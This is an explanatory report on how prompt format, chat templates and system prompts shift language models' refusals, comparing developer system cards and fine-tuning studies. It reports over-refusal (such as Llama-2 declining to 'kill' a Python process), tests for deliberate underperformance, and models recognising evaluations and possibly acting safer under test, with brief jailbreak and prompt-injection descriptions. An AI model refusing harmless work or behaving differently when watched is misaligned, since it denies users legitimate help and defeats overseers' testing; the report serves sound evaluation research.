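# Format sensitivity of language-model safety behaviour and the missing pre-release test

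## Prompt formats, chat templates and safety tests

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn during training to refuse some requests and answer others. A model's safety behaviour is what it does when a request or situation calls for refusal, caution or honesty. This behaviour can depend on the format of the request. Format is everything about how a request reaches the model other than its meaning, including wording, language, layout and the text that software adds around it. Format sensitivity is how much safety behaviour changes when only the format changes. No widely adopted standard requires developers to measure it before they release a model.

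Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, and unsafe compliance is giving usable help with a harmful one. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes an example of over-refusal from Llama-2, a chat model from Meta. In reply to the question "How do I kill a Python process?", the model declined to help harm or kill "any living being, including a Python process". Killing a process means stopping a running computer program, so the question is harmless, though it shares a verb with harmful ones.

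A model receives a question as part of a longer string, which software can build in more than one way. In a version with role markers, the string begins with a special marker for the start of a message, followed by the word "user", the question, and a marker for the end of the message. It ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. A plain-text version has no special markers. It consists of an English sentence announcing an instruction, the label "Instruction", the question, and the label "Response". A person would read the two as the same question. Al Hasan and Biswas used each model's own markers wherever it had them, so they did not learn how Llama-2 would have answered the plain-text version.

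### Who decides what the model reads

A chat template is the rule that turns a conversation into the single string a model reads, with markers for who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used library for running downloadable models, describes the input as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The template converts this list into tokens, the word fragments on which a model operates. Even chat models built on the same base model can use different templates, as Mistral and Zephyr do. An older version of the manual said that no standard existed for the markers and warned that a model performs "a lot worse" with the wrong format. A template can also write part of the reply in advance. In the example in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, the string ends with an empty pair of "thinking" markers, which the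 template adds before the model generates any text.

When a company hosts a model on its own servers, it applies the template for the user. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them with a template of their choice. OpenAI says in its format guide for the open-weight gpt-oss models that people who use them through a provider can ignore the format, but people who build their own software must apply it, because without it the model "will not work correctly". Providers can also apply the format incorrectly, so OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* gives them a way to check and warns that errors in the input format can cascade into the output. Both guides warn about malfunction in general and don't single out refusals.

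Developers usually ship a default template with the model. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* explains that this template is stored with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and shows users how to write their own. Cloud hosts also accept custom templates. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* describes two ways for customers of Amazon's Bedrock service to supply one. The same set of parameters may therefore run with several templates at once, and a developer's pre-release test covers only the templates the developer tried.

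A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message, usually by the developer or by the deployer, the business that builds a product on the model. It appears in the string as a marked message or, for gpt-oss, as two. The first is a "system" message with the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff, the date and the level of reasoning effort. The second is a "developer" message with the instructions that most people would call the system prompt. The markers also show which instructions take priority in a conflict. OpenAI's harmony guide ranks system above developer and developer above user.

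Format has three layers: the chat template, the system prompt, and the wording, language and layout of the message. The user writes the message, the deployer usually writes the system prompt, and whoever runs the model chooses the template. Testers can vary each layer separately. The *chat templates* page for lm-evaluation-harness, a common tool for running benchmarks, lists one option that applies the chat template, another that inserts a system prompt, and further formats for laying out the question.

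A system prompt can count as a pure change of format only if it has no bearing on whether a request is acceptable. "You are a helpful assistant" qualifies because it doesn't change the meaning of a later request. "You serve licensed pharmacists" may change which answer is right, so a model that responds differently under that prompt may be behaving correctly.

### Why format can change a refusal

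Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with help, and adjusting its parameters until it reproduces the pattern. These examples cover a limited range of formats, often a single chat template, a few system prompts and mostly the major languages. The model can fit them by learning to refuse harmful requests in any format, or only in the formats used in training. These two rules lead to different behaviour only when a request arrives in a format that the training left out.

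There is some evidence that models learn the narrower sort of rule. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a model refuses depends too heavily on information gathered in the fixed template text between the user's request and the reply. They call for safety training that relies less on that text. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a related experiment in which the only change to a set of safety-training responses was to add "Thank you for asking!" to the start of each one. The phrase has nothing to do with safety, yet models trained on the altered set refused more harmless requests than models trained on the original, because a fixed piece of text had become associated with refusing. The experiment changed responses rather than chat templates, so it makes the same mechanism plausible for templates but doesn't demonstrate it. *Keeping LLMs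 Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) provides more direct evidence, finding that Llama-2 models given further training were generally safer under chat-style templates than under plain-text ones.

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested whether training on many prompt formats reduces format sensitivity. They trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, with several phrasings of each task, and tested them on 11 datasets of unseen tasks. Varied phrasing generally helped, but under every method a gap of 40–57% of performance remained between the best and the worst prompt. One method penalised differences between a model's outputs for two phrasings of the same example. On tasks like those in training, it made the two Llama models' outputs more consistent across phrasings than any other method did, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. The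 models were small and the scores measured how closely short answers matched a reference text, so the results do not show how format affects refusals. They are still evidence against assuming that robustness to the formats in training will carry over to other formats.

### How a safety test works

A safety test has four parts: a set of prompts, the model's responses to them, a grader that labels each response, and a rate computed from the labels. The grader may be a person but is now usually another model.

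The audit by Al Hasan and Biswas shows the whole procedure at scale. They ran 21 open-weight models on four public sets of English prompts, some harmless and some toxic, and collected over 7.1 million responses. Each model received the prompts in its own chat template, or in a standard fallback if it had none. Two grader models then sorted every response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. From the labels come two rates:

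- over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)
- unsafe-compliance rate = P(unsafe compliance | toxic prompt)

A test needs to measure both refusals of harmless requests and unsafe compliance with toxic ones, because neither rate predicts the other. Across the 21 models, the correlation between them was −0.03. On OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests and complied unsafely with 0.30% of the toxic ones. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the figures were 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata, a model from India, did badly on both, with 40.70% and 11.70%. A change of format could move either rate, and a tester who tracked only refusals could mistake a model that had started refusing more harmless requests for one that had become safer.

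Safety test results depend partly on the grader. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two graders agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on unsafe compliance (0.36), mostly because they judged partly helpful answers with disclaimers differently. A grader's labels also depend on the wording of its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that a single grader labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across twelve versions of the grading instructions. Results differed by up to 20 percentage points between versions that varied only in surface phrasing. A grader commonly receives the user's request along with the response, as it did in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, so rewording the request also changes the grader's input. Some of an apparent format effect may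 therefore come from the grader rather than from a change in the tested model's behaviour.

Safety benchmarks usually present each item in only one form, its canonical prompt, and the published rate applies to that form. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) criticises the main over-refusal benchmarks for mostly evaluating each prompt independently. This measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, but not whether a small rewording would change whether it refuses.

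### Ordinary variation and adversarial testing

Testers vary prompts either to measure the effect of ordinary variation or to find the worst input. To measure ordinary variation, they choose a range of formats in advance based on what people plausibly use, not on which formats produced bad answers. They then run the same items through every format and report how the rates change. In adversarial testing, the tester studies the responses, keeps whatever weakens the refusal and builds on it. The results depend on the tester's skill and patience. They can show that a failure exists, but they give little idea how often someone who is not looking for that failure will encounter it.

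The same string can belong to either kind of test, because the tests differ in how the tester picks the inputs. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) treats translated and multi-turn versions of a request as attacks, and reports that versions with the same meaning led to different safety outcomes. But a person who writes in Swahili because they speak it is not attacking the model.

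Benchmarks tend to include plain queries and deliberately disguised ones but leave out innocent paraphrases. The Chinese-language benchmark in *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), for example, has 538 plain queries and 8,877 versions of them produced by 21 attack methods. This allows a comparison between plain and disguised queries, but an innocent paraphrase of a plain query would fit in neither set.

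### What experiments on accuracy found

Research on ordinary format variation began by measuring its effect on models' test accuracy rather than on safety. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar that generates equivalent layouts of a task. The grammar varies the punctuation after a label such as "Passage", the capitals, the spacing, and whether answer options carry letters or Roman numerals. They limited it to formats that a "non-adversarial user" might plausibly choose. For each model and task, they computed the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

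The largest spread was 76 percentage points, in LLaMA-2-13B, but the median across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats for each, was 7.5 points. Ten formats give only a lower bound on the spread, because testing more could widen it but not narrow it. With 320 formats, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When one of two Llama models led the other by at least two points under one format, there was about a 14% chance that another format reversed the lead by at least two points.

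Larger models soon appeared less sensitive to format, with exceptions. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared the same prompts written in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. GPT-3.5's scores varied by up to 40% on a code-translation task, and the researchers judged GPT-4 more robust. But on one programming test, a version of GPT-4 scored 76.2% with plain text and 21.95% with JSON, a wider gap than for either version of GPT-3.5.

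A larger comparison followed in 2025. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested eight small open models on 52 tasks, with format components in the style of Sclar and colleagues, and added two of the leading models of the time on ten of those tasks. The average spreads on the ten tasks were:

| Model | Average spread (accuracy points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 |
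| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 |

On single tasks, the two leading models still reached 8 to 10 points. Asking each question in several formats and taking the majority answer cut the averages to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. This method suits multiple-choice questions but is harder to apply to a chatbot's free-text replies, which have no short list of options to vote on.

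Part of the measured format sensitivity may come from the scoring rather than the models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that changing the format changes how a model phrases its answers, and that rigid scoring rules mark correct answers wrong when the phrasing is unexpected. On a science quiz, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across twelve prompt templates was 0.28 under conventional scoring and 0.005 with a model as grader. This is a serious objection to taking the early spreads at face value, and it also applies to Seleznyov and colleagues, who used similar scoring.

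All of this work measured task accuracy, not safety. A few tasks in the 2025 comparison asked models to detect harassment or racial stereotypes, but labelling a text as harassment is different from refusing to write one. A small spread in accuracy also doesn't guarantee a small spread in refusals, since a near-constant average can hide changes in individual answers. When Hua and colleagues had people check the answers, 73% of questions were answered correctly under all twelve templates or incorrectly under all twelve. For the other 27%, whether the answer was correct depended on the template. If refusals behave the same way, a model could comply with harmful requests at much the same rate in every format but comply with different requests in each.

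## What developers report when they release a model

A system card, also called a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Developers run most of these tests themselves on their own private prompts, so nobody can compare one company's scores on them with another's. Shared benchmarks such as AILuminate and HELM Safety test many companies' models on the same prompts. As an exception, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025.

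A card can show format sensitivity only if it reports results for the same requests in at least two formats. Most of the numbers in recent cards are single rates, which may be accurate but don't show how the model would have behaved if the same people had made the same requests in another format.

### How OpenAI lays out a card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is a useful example because it is short and its main safety test reappears in the later card for GPT-5.6. It opens with a few paragraphs on training data, then reports results on disallowed content, images, conversations about mental health, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health advice, factual errors and bias. Roughly the second half covers dangerous capabilities in biology, cybersecurity and AI research.

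OpenAI's disallowed-content test uses conversations that represent difficult examples from real use of its products. OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It tests the model without the filters that surround it in the finished product. The main score, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.957 on non-violent illegal activity and 0.703 on gore.

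Because the prompts resemble what real users wrote, they probably vary in wording more than those in a typical academic benchmark. But OpenAI publishes only one rate per category, so a reader can't tell whether a conversation that passed would also have passed in another wording or language. The score also doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model that refused every request would score 1.000.

The card gives some information about uncertainty by marking with an asterisk each category in which GPT-5.5 Instant differs significantly from its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. Only two categories have one, gore (down from 0.867 to 0.703) and sexual content (down from 0.857 to 0.806). The score for hate fell further than the score for sexual content, from 0.904 to 0.827, but has no asterisk.

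This is possible because of how the test of significance works. OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which ignores every prompt on which the two models received the same verdict. Let b be the number of prompts that only the older model handled safely, and c the number that only the newer one did. If the models are equally safe, each of these b + c prompts is as likely to favour one model as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

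p = 2 × P(X ≤ min(b, c)), where X is the number of heads in b + c fair tosses

If 10 prompts became unsafe with the new model and 2 became safe, the score would fall by eight prompts and p would be about 0.04, which most researchers would call significant. If 20 became unsafe and 12 became safe, the score would also fall by eight, but p would be about 0.22. The hate category may therefore have had more changes in both directions, or fewer prompts. Readers can't tell which, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many prompts changed in each direction.

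The same calculation would work for one model under two formats, with "original wording" and "new wording" replacing "older model" and "newer model". The counts b and c would matter even more there, because a format change that makes responses to 20 requests unsafe and responses to 20 others safe leaves the average unchanged.

In the mental-health tests, a simulated user talks to the model over many turns, and each message the user writes depends on the model's last reply. OpenAI grades every reply and reports that 91.3% of GPT-5.5 Instant's replies in the self-harm conversations followed its policies. The tests catch failures that develop over a long exchange, which single questions would miss. They do not isolate the effect of wording, because two simulated conversations differ in content as well as phrasing.

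Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In OpenAI's test, the attacker adapts and escalates over several turns, and OpenAI reports the worst-case rate at which the model resists. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than definitive", partly because the grader must also be robust to every attack. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads through a tool, such as a connected email account. GPT-5.5 Instant resisted 99.2% of the known prompt injections in OpenAI's test. This test involves format, since the model must tell the user's instructions from other text in its input, but it doesn't measure whether the model's safety behaviour changes with the wording of the user's request.

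OpenAI already uses a paired design in the card's bias test. A user introduces themselves with a name more common among men, such as Brian, or among women, such as Ashley, and then makes the same request. A grader model compares the replies for harmful stereotypes. The set has more than 600 prompts, and the difference between the two groups of names was small and statistically indistinguishable from the previous model's. Because only the name changes, a difference in the replies points to the name as the cause. A test of format sensitivity would work the same way but vary the wording or language of the request instead of the name.

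### Anthropic's results with and without a system prompt

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, contains a clear counterexample to the claim that developers never report such comparisons. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards around it. Anthropic put harmful and harmless requests to the model in two ways: through the API, the interface for software developers, with no system prompt; and on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, with a nearly final version of the system prompt that ordinary users' conversations would carry. The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic published the same four numbers for earlier models:

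| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, no system prompt | The same, on claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | The same, on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Without a system prompt, 5.33% of Fable 5.1's replies to harmful requests gave some help with the harm. On claude.ai the rate was 0.47%, about an eleventh of that. Anthropic's ranges for these rates, ±0.73 and ±0.08 points, are far too small to explain the difference.

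The ranking of the models also changes with the setting. Opus 5 was 1.67 points safer than Fable 5.1 without a system prompt but 0.99 points less safe on claude.ai. Sclar and colleagues found similar reversals when they changed the punctuation and spacing of test questions, though they measured accuracy rather than safety. A customer trying to choose the safer model would need to know which setting the published rate came from.

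Over-refusal rose on claude.ai for every model in the table. The increases were small, and a third of a percent is a low rate, but a card that reported only the results on harmful requests would have made the system prompt look like an improvement with no downside.

These results do not cleanly measure format sensitivity. Anthropic says that the claude.ai prompt contains safety instructions, so the two settings differ in what the model is told to do as well as in how the request reaches it. Anthropic would need a third setting with a neutral system prompt to separate the two effects. Many businesses that use Claude through the API write their own system prompts, for example for a shopping assistant or a coding tool, so their products match neither setting that Anthropic tested.

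The language results are less informative than the system-prompt results because Anthropic combines all seven languages into one rate. An average of 94.67% could mean the model was about equally safe in all of them or, if each language had the same number of prompts, that it scored 96% in six and about 87% in the seventh. Anthropic tested the model in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, so it presumably has a separate figure for each.

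The card describes the effect of rewording but gives no rate. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts and judged that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to "framings that could legitimize a harmful request". For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the task as an academic or historical exercise. It is debatable whether this counts as a change of format, since a real historian's request may deserve a different answer. Still, it is evidence that how a request is presented continues to affect one of the leading models, and that Anthropic looks for such effects.

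Anthropic used a deliberately strict grader, and most of the gap in the table between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 without a system prompt came from questions about illegal drugs. On these questions, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name a dose for an injection and then explained how to make injecting safer. A test that only looked for a refusal at the start of the reply would have passed many of these answers, and some experts in drug treatment might pass them too.

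The 0% over-refusal rate on harmless test prompts applies to the model without the production safeguards. Customers use Fable 5.1 with classifiers, separate programs that block requests about certain biology and cybersecurity topics. Anthropic acknowledges that these will continue to block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution". Someone doing legitimate security work could therefore get more refusals than the table suggests.

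### The two cards compared

The table below compares what the two companies published about harmful requests in general, excluding specialist tests in biology and cybersecurity. "Reported" means that the card gives separate results. "Partly reported" means that it gives a combined figure, a description or a limited measure. "Not reported" means that the card gives no result, though the company may have run the test.

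| Question | GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Same request, reworded | Not reported | Partly reported: effect of framing described, no rate |
| Other languages | Not reported | Partly reported: seven languages in one rate |
| Different or absent system prompt | Not reported | Reported: no prompt and the claude.ai prompt |
| Altered chat template | Not reported | Not reported |
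| Over-refusal | Not reported | Reported |
| Uncertainty | Partly reported: significance marks | Reported: ranges around the main rates |

The missing information on chat templates matters less for these models than it would for open-weight ones, because customers can't normally replace the template. The other gaps concern things customers routinely change.

Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026 and six days later added a note on its alignment tests, which look for a model acting against its developers' or users' intentions. In the note, OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to tests of refusal.

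Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, came out in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, found "some noticeable slippage" on its harmlessness scores, although most of the rates remained very high. The classifiers also changed. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests in early testing than with Fable 5.1, and says that the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, users are getting fewer mistaken refusals. But a count of blocked requests is not an over-refusal rate, because it includes both harmless requests that were wrongly blocked and harmful ones that were rightly blocked.

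Google's approach is broadly similar. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Google combines automated safety tests with manual red-teaming, in which specialists try to break the model's safeguards. In its documents for Gemini models, Google reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities.

### Does adversarial testing already cover format?

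A developer could object that a separate format test is unnecessary because red-teamers already reword requests, switch languages, invent characters and spread a request over many turns until something works. A model that withstands these deliberate changes in format should also withstand accidental ones.

For a given set of requests, the worst-case rate of unsafe compliance can never be lower than the ordinary rate. The worst-case rate counts every request for which at least one possible format produces unsafe compliance, while the ordinary rate measures how often a typical format does. If a complete search found that only 1% of requests had any format that produced unsafe compliance, the rate in ordinary use of those requests could not exceed 1%.

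External tests of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 produced few successful attacks. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many tasks. 10a Labs, another company, ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information on two of 200 queries. Half of the queries were harmful and half were dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful applications. Both successes were on dual-use queries.

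Yet the same card contains the 5.33% rate of unsafe compliance with direct, single-message requests. The two results are compatible because the tests covered different subjects and different systems. The outside testers concentrated on cybersecurity and attacked the model with its classifiers in place. The 5.33% comes from tests across 16 policy areas, with no classifiers or system prompt, and drugs accounted for most of the shortfall against Opus 5.

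No real search is complete, either. Attackers have no reason to try a polite paraphrase or a plain translation if a more elaborate approach looks promising, and their success depends on how much effort they can put in. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of AI agents' hacking abilities by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. That test measured what a model could do, not how easily it could be made to do it, but the budget matters in both cases, so a failed search shows only that the attack did not succeed within the budget.

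Suppose two models are each tested on 100 harmful requests, with every request tried in ten wordings. The first model complies with 40 of the requests, but only in one wording each. The second complies with 40 of them in all ten wordings. Both have a union rate (the share of items that produce an unsafe response in at least one format) of 40%, so a worst-case score treats them as equally safe. But a user who picked one of these 1,000 prompts at random would get harmful help from the first model 4% of the time and from the second 40% of the time.

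OpenAI recognises this limit in its playbook. It recommends that safeguard tests "match the adversary", so a claim that a model resists experts should be tested with the strongest credible attack. It also warns that a test with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe a problem is. On this view, testing with an expert attack supports claims only about expert attackers, and a different test is needed for everyone else.

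Adversarial testing is weakest at detecting over-refusal, because attackers want harmful help and so don't record refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in resistance to attack, but a model that refused all requests, including harmless ones, would have scored 100%.

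Responding to attacks can also make over-refusal worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted the two models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks decline. Moving a refusal boundary usually affects both harmful and harmless requests. If some harmful requests are disguised as fiction and a developer trains the model to be more cautious about them, novelists may get more refusals than people who ask for the same information directly. Only a test with harmless requests in several formats, including fiction, would reveal this.

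The objection is therefore only partly right. A thorough attack that fails is good evidence about how the same system handles ordinary wording on the same subject. But it doesn't measure how often ordinary variation changes the outcome, or test for over-refusal. A format test can't replace red-teaming, since a model might handle ten everyday wordings perfectly and still fail against a determined attacker. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every kind of malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had given them, and testing a fixed list of paraphrases would probably not have uncovered it.

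### What the developers recommend

On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published recommendations for building safety evaluations. The company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). It warned that results can change with seemingly minor choices, including whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended and how the answer options are arranged. Anthropic's earlier *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) said that many existing tests were limited as indicators of a model's abilities or safety.

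The November advice is for developers to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. It recommends testing in conversations of several turns, because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. It also recommends that developers check grader models against human experts, report statistical uncertainty and document the configuration they tested, so that others can reproduce the result.

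Anthropic's September card does much of this. It reports both rates with ranges, includes long conversations and documents two configurations. It covers format in less depth. Anthropic warns about the order of answer options, so it could be expected to publish what happens when the user's wording changes, but the card has no such figure. OpenAI's May card includes long conversations and a significance test, but its general safety results have no over-refusal rate, which Anthropic considers essential.

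Anthropic's separate guide, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, deals with format more directly. It accompanies a $5 million grant programme for research on how AI affects its users. Under reliability, it advises researchers to "avoid small prompt or format changes". It also lists tests whose scores "shift with superficial prompt or configuration changes" among common flaws, and calls such tests trivially easy to game.

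The advice to keep the prompt format fixed is good for some purposes. If a researcher tests one model with a question in plain text and another with the same question in a numbered list, the difference in their scores may come from the list. A fixed format removes that explanation. It also prevents a developer from trying several layouts and publishing only the best score.

A score that changes with the format may reflect a fault in the test or a real property of the model. Hua and colleagues showed that rigid scoring can create differences that largely disappear with a better grader, in which case the test is at fault. But if people read the replies and agree that the model helped with a harmful request in one wording and refused it in another, the test has measured the model correctly. Fixing the format would then make the score more stable by hiding this difference in behaviour. Researchers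 can instead run the whole test in several formats, keeping each format identical for all models, so that the comparison between models stays fair and the differences between formats can be reported as well.

The guide does recommend other kinds of variety. Scenarios should differ in tone and situation, and researchers should consider regional and linguistic differences, such as slang and coded terms. The guide also says the means of access should match the claim, so researchers should not test the API to measure risk in a consumer chatbot. The gap between Anthropic's two settings for Fable 5.1 shows why the means of access matters.

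The guide suggests at least 1,000 items for simple single-message tests, which is enough to find large format effects but not small ones. If the true rate of unsafe compliance is 5%, a test of 1,000 prompts will usually give a result within about 1.4 points of it. At Fable 5.1's over-refusal rate on claude.ai (0.34%), 1,000 harmless prompts would produce three or four refusals. A format that doubled the rate would add three or four more, which is hard to tell from chance. Leading models now have such low rates on many tests that a developer would need far more prompts, or prompts closer to the borderline, to detect such a change.

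In its playbook of 29 May, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to state whether a test supports a claim about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. It also asks them to describe the system they tested, including its reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and "harness", OpenAI's word for the structure through which a model carries out a task. The glossary counts prompts as part of the harness, so an evaluator who followed the playbook would have to describe the prompts but would not have to vary them. The playbook does not discuss rewording, translation or chat templates, and none of its three kinds of claim covers how often ordinary use goes wrong.

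OpenAI's cards meet some of these requests. The GPT-5.5 Instant card makes clear that the disallowed-content tests ran without the surrounding filters, though that section doesn't specify a system prompt. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because most use happens there, and its capability tests at the highest. Reasoning effort changes how much work the model does before it answers, so it isn't a matter of format. The choice is still relevant because OpenAI uses one setting to represent most users, and the safety results apply to other users only if the model behaves the same way at their settings.

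Outside researchers doubt that such extrapolation is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure results provide much information beyond the specific settings tested.

One reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's playbook cites work by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, on whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model still answered correctly, but it showed at least moderate signs of suspecting a test in 52% of samples, compared with 0% of comparison samples without that threat. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes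 their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Format may be one of the cues a model uses to distinguish tests from real use. A tidy, self-contained harmful question looks like a benchmark item, while a rambling message with spelling mistakes looks like it came from a real user. If a model is more careful when a prompt looks like a test, a benchmark of only tidy questions will overestimate its safety. Adding realistic wordings would help expose the difference, but the tester would still have to work out whether the model responded to the wording itself or to the prompt looking less like a test.

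## Open-weight models with and without their chat template

Open-weight models are the clearest case where the tested format may differ from the one in use, because each host has to rebuild the string the model reads. A mistake may change the model's behaviour somewhat without producing an error message, so the published refusal rate can apply to a format that some users never get.

Chat templates are one of several things that vary between companies that host open-weight models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a measurement study of these companies, lists differences in safety filters, numerical precision and request handling. It concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using.

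### Fine-tuning in one template and serving in another

Businesses often fine-tune an open-weight model, training it further on examples of their own task, with no intention of making it unsafe. Some of the best early evidence comes from *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), which showed that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals and that the damage depends on the templates used during and after fine-tuning.

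They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and then sent it 400 direct harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The figures for the fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs:

| Template in fine-tuning | Harmful replies with the chat template | Harmful replies with the chat template and a safety prompt |
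|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Plain text | 7.83% | 0.42% |
| Chat template | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Chat template and safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

The safety prompt was the system prompt that Meta recommended for Llama 2, which asks the model to be helpful, honest and safe. Using it in both fine-tuning and service looks like the careful choice, but it gave the least safe result in the table. Leaving the prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it afterwards, which Lyu and colleagues call "pure tuning, safe testing", reduced the rate of harmful replies from 18.08% to 1.08%. Accuracy on the maths problems was slightly lower, at 30.0% against 33.5%, though the original model scored only 6.5% with the same safety prompt.

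Following the advice also cut harmful replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 27% to 4.5%. The drop was much smaller for Llama fine-tuned on medical conversations, from 3.75% to 1.5%. Adding 2,483 examples of refusals to the maths data nearly eliminated harmful replies to requests that resembled the examples, but it was less effective on 100 harmful requests in an unfamiliar style. A model with the safety prompt throughout still gave harmful replies to 12% of those, compared with 4% for a model prompted as advised.

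Nobody knows exactly why this works. The researchers guess on their conference poster that fine-tuning overwrites the model's behaviour under the template used in fine-tuning, while under a different template the model can still apply its new maths skill and also processes the safety instructions properly.

Like Anthropic's claude.ai prompt, the safety prompt changes the instructions as well as the format. The original model gives a cleaner comparison because it was tested without a safety prompt in every format. Its rate of harmful replies was 2.75% in the bare chat template and 11.75% and 16.25% in two plain-text layouts. The advice also depends on the host serving the model as its maker intended. The model that gave harmful replies 1.08% of the time in the recommended arrangement did so 34.08% of the time in one of the plain-text layouts.

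Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, found a similar problem in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". They distilled three small models on ordinary instructions, with or without the chat template, and tested every model with the template. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, the harmful-response rate of Google's Gemma 2 2B rose from 16% to 19% after distillation without the template, and to 51% after distillation with it.

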